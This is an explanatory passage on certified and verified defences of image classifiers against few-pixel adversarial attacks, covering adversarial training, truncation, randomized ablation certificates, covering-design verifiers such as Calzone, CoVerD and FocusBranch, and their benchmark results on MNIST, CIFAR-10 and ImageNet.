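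Training also becomes unstable for a reason specific to few-pixel attacks. A tiny update to the weights can make a completely different set of pixels the most damaging. The attacked image then changes abruptly, and so does the gradient that guides the next update. Zhong and colleagues prove that the gradient can change more when the attacks before and after the update are farther apart, and this distance can be much larger when pixels may take any colour. They smooth the training objective by using target probabilities less extreme than 0 and 1, together with a loss like that of sTRADES. This greatly reduces the gap between one-step and 20-step training.

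Another approach is truncation, which discards the largest and smallest of a unit's weighted inputs before adding up the rest. A unit normally adds all of them, so one extreme value can dominate the sum. If the weighted inputs are 1, 2, 2, 3 and 100, dropping one from each end reduces the sum from 108 to 7. *Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training for ℓ0-Bounded Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports that truncation combined with adversarial training was effective against few-pixel attacks in earlier experiments.

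### A guarantee from random pixels

Any of these defences could still fail against a better attack, but Levine and Feizi's randomized ablation comes with a certificate. It classifies many copies of an image, each with h of the n pixels kept at random and the rest marked as missing, and returns the most common label.

If an attacker changes one pixel, a random copy includes it with probability h/n. Copies without that pixel are the same as before the attack, so their votes can't change.

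For r changed pixels, count the copies that include none of them. There are C(n, h) ways to choose h pixels from n, and C(n − r, h) of them avoid all r changed pixels. The probability that a copy includes at least one changed pixel is therefore

Δ = 1 − C(n − r, h) / C(n, h)

In the worst case, every copy that includes a changed pixel switches its vote from the winning label to the same rival. The winning label's share of the votes then falls by at most Δ. If that share starts at p and p − Δ is above one half, no change to r pixels can make another label win.

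An MNIST image has n = 784 pixels. With h = 45 and r = 1,

Δ = 45/784 = 5.74%

With r = 2, a copy avoids the first changed pixel with probability 739/784. Given that, it avoids the second with probability 738/783, so

Δ = 1 − (739/784) × (738/783) = 11.16%

This is slightly less than twice 5.74%, because some copies include both pixels.

| Changed pixels | Largest possible loss of votes | Share of votes needed for a certificate |
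|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7% | over 55.7% |
| 2 | 11.2% | over 61.2% |
| 8 | 37.8% | over 87.8% |
| 11 | 48.0% | over 98.0% |
| 12 | 51.1% | impossible |

Even a unanimous vote can certify no more than 11 pixels with these settings.

There are too many possible copies to classify them all, so Levine and Feizi sample 1,000 to find the leading label and another 10,000 to estimate its share of the vote. If the network classifies 9,000 of the 10,000 as "3", the true share is at least about 89.5% with 95% confidence, which is enough to certify the label against changes to 8 pixels but not 9. The guarantee is statistical, and it applies to the vote rather than to the underlying network.

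Comparing the winner's share with the runner-up's, instead of with one half, can give a stronger certificate. The winner may lose up to Δ and the runner-up may gain up to Δ, so the label is safe if their shares differ by more than 2Δ. If the winner has 60% and no rival has more than 10%, comparing with one half certifies only one changed pixel, whereas comparing with the runner-up certifies four. However, the defender must estimate several shares at once, which makes each estimate less certain.

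### What the vote costs

The network's input has to mark which pixels are missing, because a missing pixel isn't the same as a black one. For grey images, Levine and Feizi use two numbers per pixel, the brightness and one minus the brightness. These add up to 1 for any real pixel, while a missing pixel is (0, 0). Filling the gaps with average grey worked almost as well. A method by other researchers fills them with random values, so the input doesn't show which pixels are real. On MNIST, its median certificate covered changes to 4 pixels, compared with 8 for Levine and Feizi's ablation method.

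In the next table, the certified median is the largest number of changed pixels for which at least half of all test images are both classified correctly and certified.

| Dataset | Pixels kept | Accuracy of the vote | Accuracy of an ordinary network | Certified median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45 of 784 | 96.7% | 99.1% | 8 |
| MNIST | 100 of 784 | 98.8% | 99.1% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 of 1,024 | 78.3% | 93.0% | 7 |
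| CIFAR-10 | 150 of 1,024 | 85.2% | 93.0% | 4 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 of 50,176 | 61.0% | 76.2% | 16 |

Keeping more pixels makes the votes more accurate but also makes each copy more likely to include a changed pixel. On MNIST, this compromise loses little accuracy because 45 scattered pixels are usually enough to identify a digit. On CIFAR-10, getting the strongest certificate lowers accuracy by almost 15 percentage points. On ImageNet, the median certificate is 33 pixels among correctly classified photographs, and lower when misclassified ones are included. On all three datasets, one prediction takes thousands of runs of the network.

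Levine and Feizi also attacked the MNIST vote with an existing black-box method. It had to change a median of 31 pixels, compared with 9 for an ordinary network. The vote's real tolerance is probably between the certified 8 pixels and the 31 this attack needed, and a stronger attack could succeed with fewer than 31.

### Exact proofs with covering designs

Exact verification gives a guarantee for the original network, without voting. Calzone, the first exact verifier for few-pixel attacks, uses covering designs. If an image is proved safe against changes to any k pixels, every contrastive explanation for it must contain more than k pixels.

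A covering design is a collection of larger sets that together contain every set of k pixels. Take an image of seven pixels, A to G, and a budget of two. There are 21 pairs, but these seven sets of three contain them all:

ABC, ADE, AFG, BDF, BEG, CDG, CEF

Proving these seven sets safe therefore rules out every two-pixel attack. Calzone applies the idea to whole images.

1. It tests sample sets of each size up to 99 pixels, to see how often a fast verifier can prove them safe and how long this takes.
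2. From these results, it chooses the set sizes that should minimise the total time.
3. It runs the fast verifier on every set in the covering.
4. If the verifier can't prove a set safe, Calzone covers that set with smaller ones and checks those.
5. If a set of exactly k pixels still fails, an exact solver either proves it safe or finds an attack.

Using larger sets leaves fewer to check, but each one is harder to prove safe. A good covering is also hard to find, because the most compact ones come from geometry and exist only for particular numbers of points. CoVerD, the program introduced in *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs*, starts with a compact covering of more points than it needs and deletes the extra points from the sets. If we keep only pixels A to D in the example, the sets shrink to ABC, AD, BD and CD, plus some single pixels that need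 no check. The remaining sets still cover all six pairs of these pixels.

For one MNIST image with up to four pixels allowed to change, CoVerD could choose between 292,561 sets averaging 34 pixels and 137,561 sets averaging 41. It chose the smaller sets because the fast verifier could prove about 94% of 34-pixel sets safe, but only 66% of 41-pixel sets. CoVerD finished in 23.5 minutes on eight GPUs after 659,326 checks, whereas testing every set of four pixels separately would have taken almost 16 billion.

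For images that turned out to be safe, CoVerD was on average 2.8 times as fast as Calzone when four pixels could change and 5.1 times as fast when five could. It also proved some images safe against six changed pixels within 42 minutes.

### Tighter limits and larger budgets

The fast verifier in Calzone and CoVerD allows every pixel in a set to change at once, although the attacker can change only k of them. Suppose k is 4 and each pixel in a 34-pixel set can lower the verifier's estimate of the margin by 0.1. Changing all 34 lowers the estimate by 3.4, but changing any four lowers it by only 0.4. If the estimate starts at 1, the verifier can't prove that the set is safe, even though no change to four of its pixels would alter the classification.

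*Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) calculates the limits for the smallest convex region that contains every k-pixel change. (A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.) A linear estimate always reaches its lowest value over this region at a real k-pixel change, so the verifier no longer counts the effects of all 34 pixels. On the hardest tests, this made the best verifier of the time 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast.

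FocusBranch, the November 2026 verifier by Deng and colleagues, also splits the problem according to which pixels the attacker changes. Deng's team compared the programs on 740 cases, allowing up to five changed pixels and 30 minutes per case. CoVerD proved 100 cases safe, CoVerD with the tighter limits proved 375, and FocusBranch proved 641. With up to six changed pixels, FocusBranch proved 367 of 646 cases safe.

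Those totals leave out images with a known attack. Including those images gives more complete results for one fully connected MNIST network with 1,000 units, which classified 99 of 100 images correctly.

| Pixels changed | Attack known | Proved safe | Undecided | Average time per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 91 | 0 | 5 seconds |
| 4 | 17 | 81 | 1 | 82 seconds |
| 5 | 31 | 47 | 21 | 192 seconds |
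| 6 | 40 | 13 | 46 | 401 seconds |

Deng and colleagues also tested a version of this network given further training to make few-pixel proofs easier. The number of images proved safe rose from 47 to 61 with five pixels and from 13 to 29 with six. But the number with a known attack hardly changed, at 30 with five pixels and 40 with six. The training seems to have done more to make the network easier to verify than to make it harder to attack.

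Network size is the main obstacle to exact proofs. On the largest network tested, which had about 35,000 units, FocusBranch proved eight of nine MNIST images safe against three changed pixels, taking 13 minutes each on average. On a CIFAR-10 network with about 4,900 units, it proved safety for four of the five images that had no known three-pixel attack. ImageNet networks are far larger, so the available guarantees for them come from changing how the classifier makes its prediction, as randomized ablation does.
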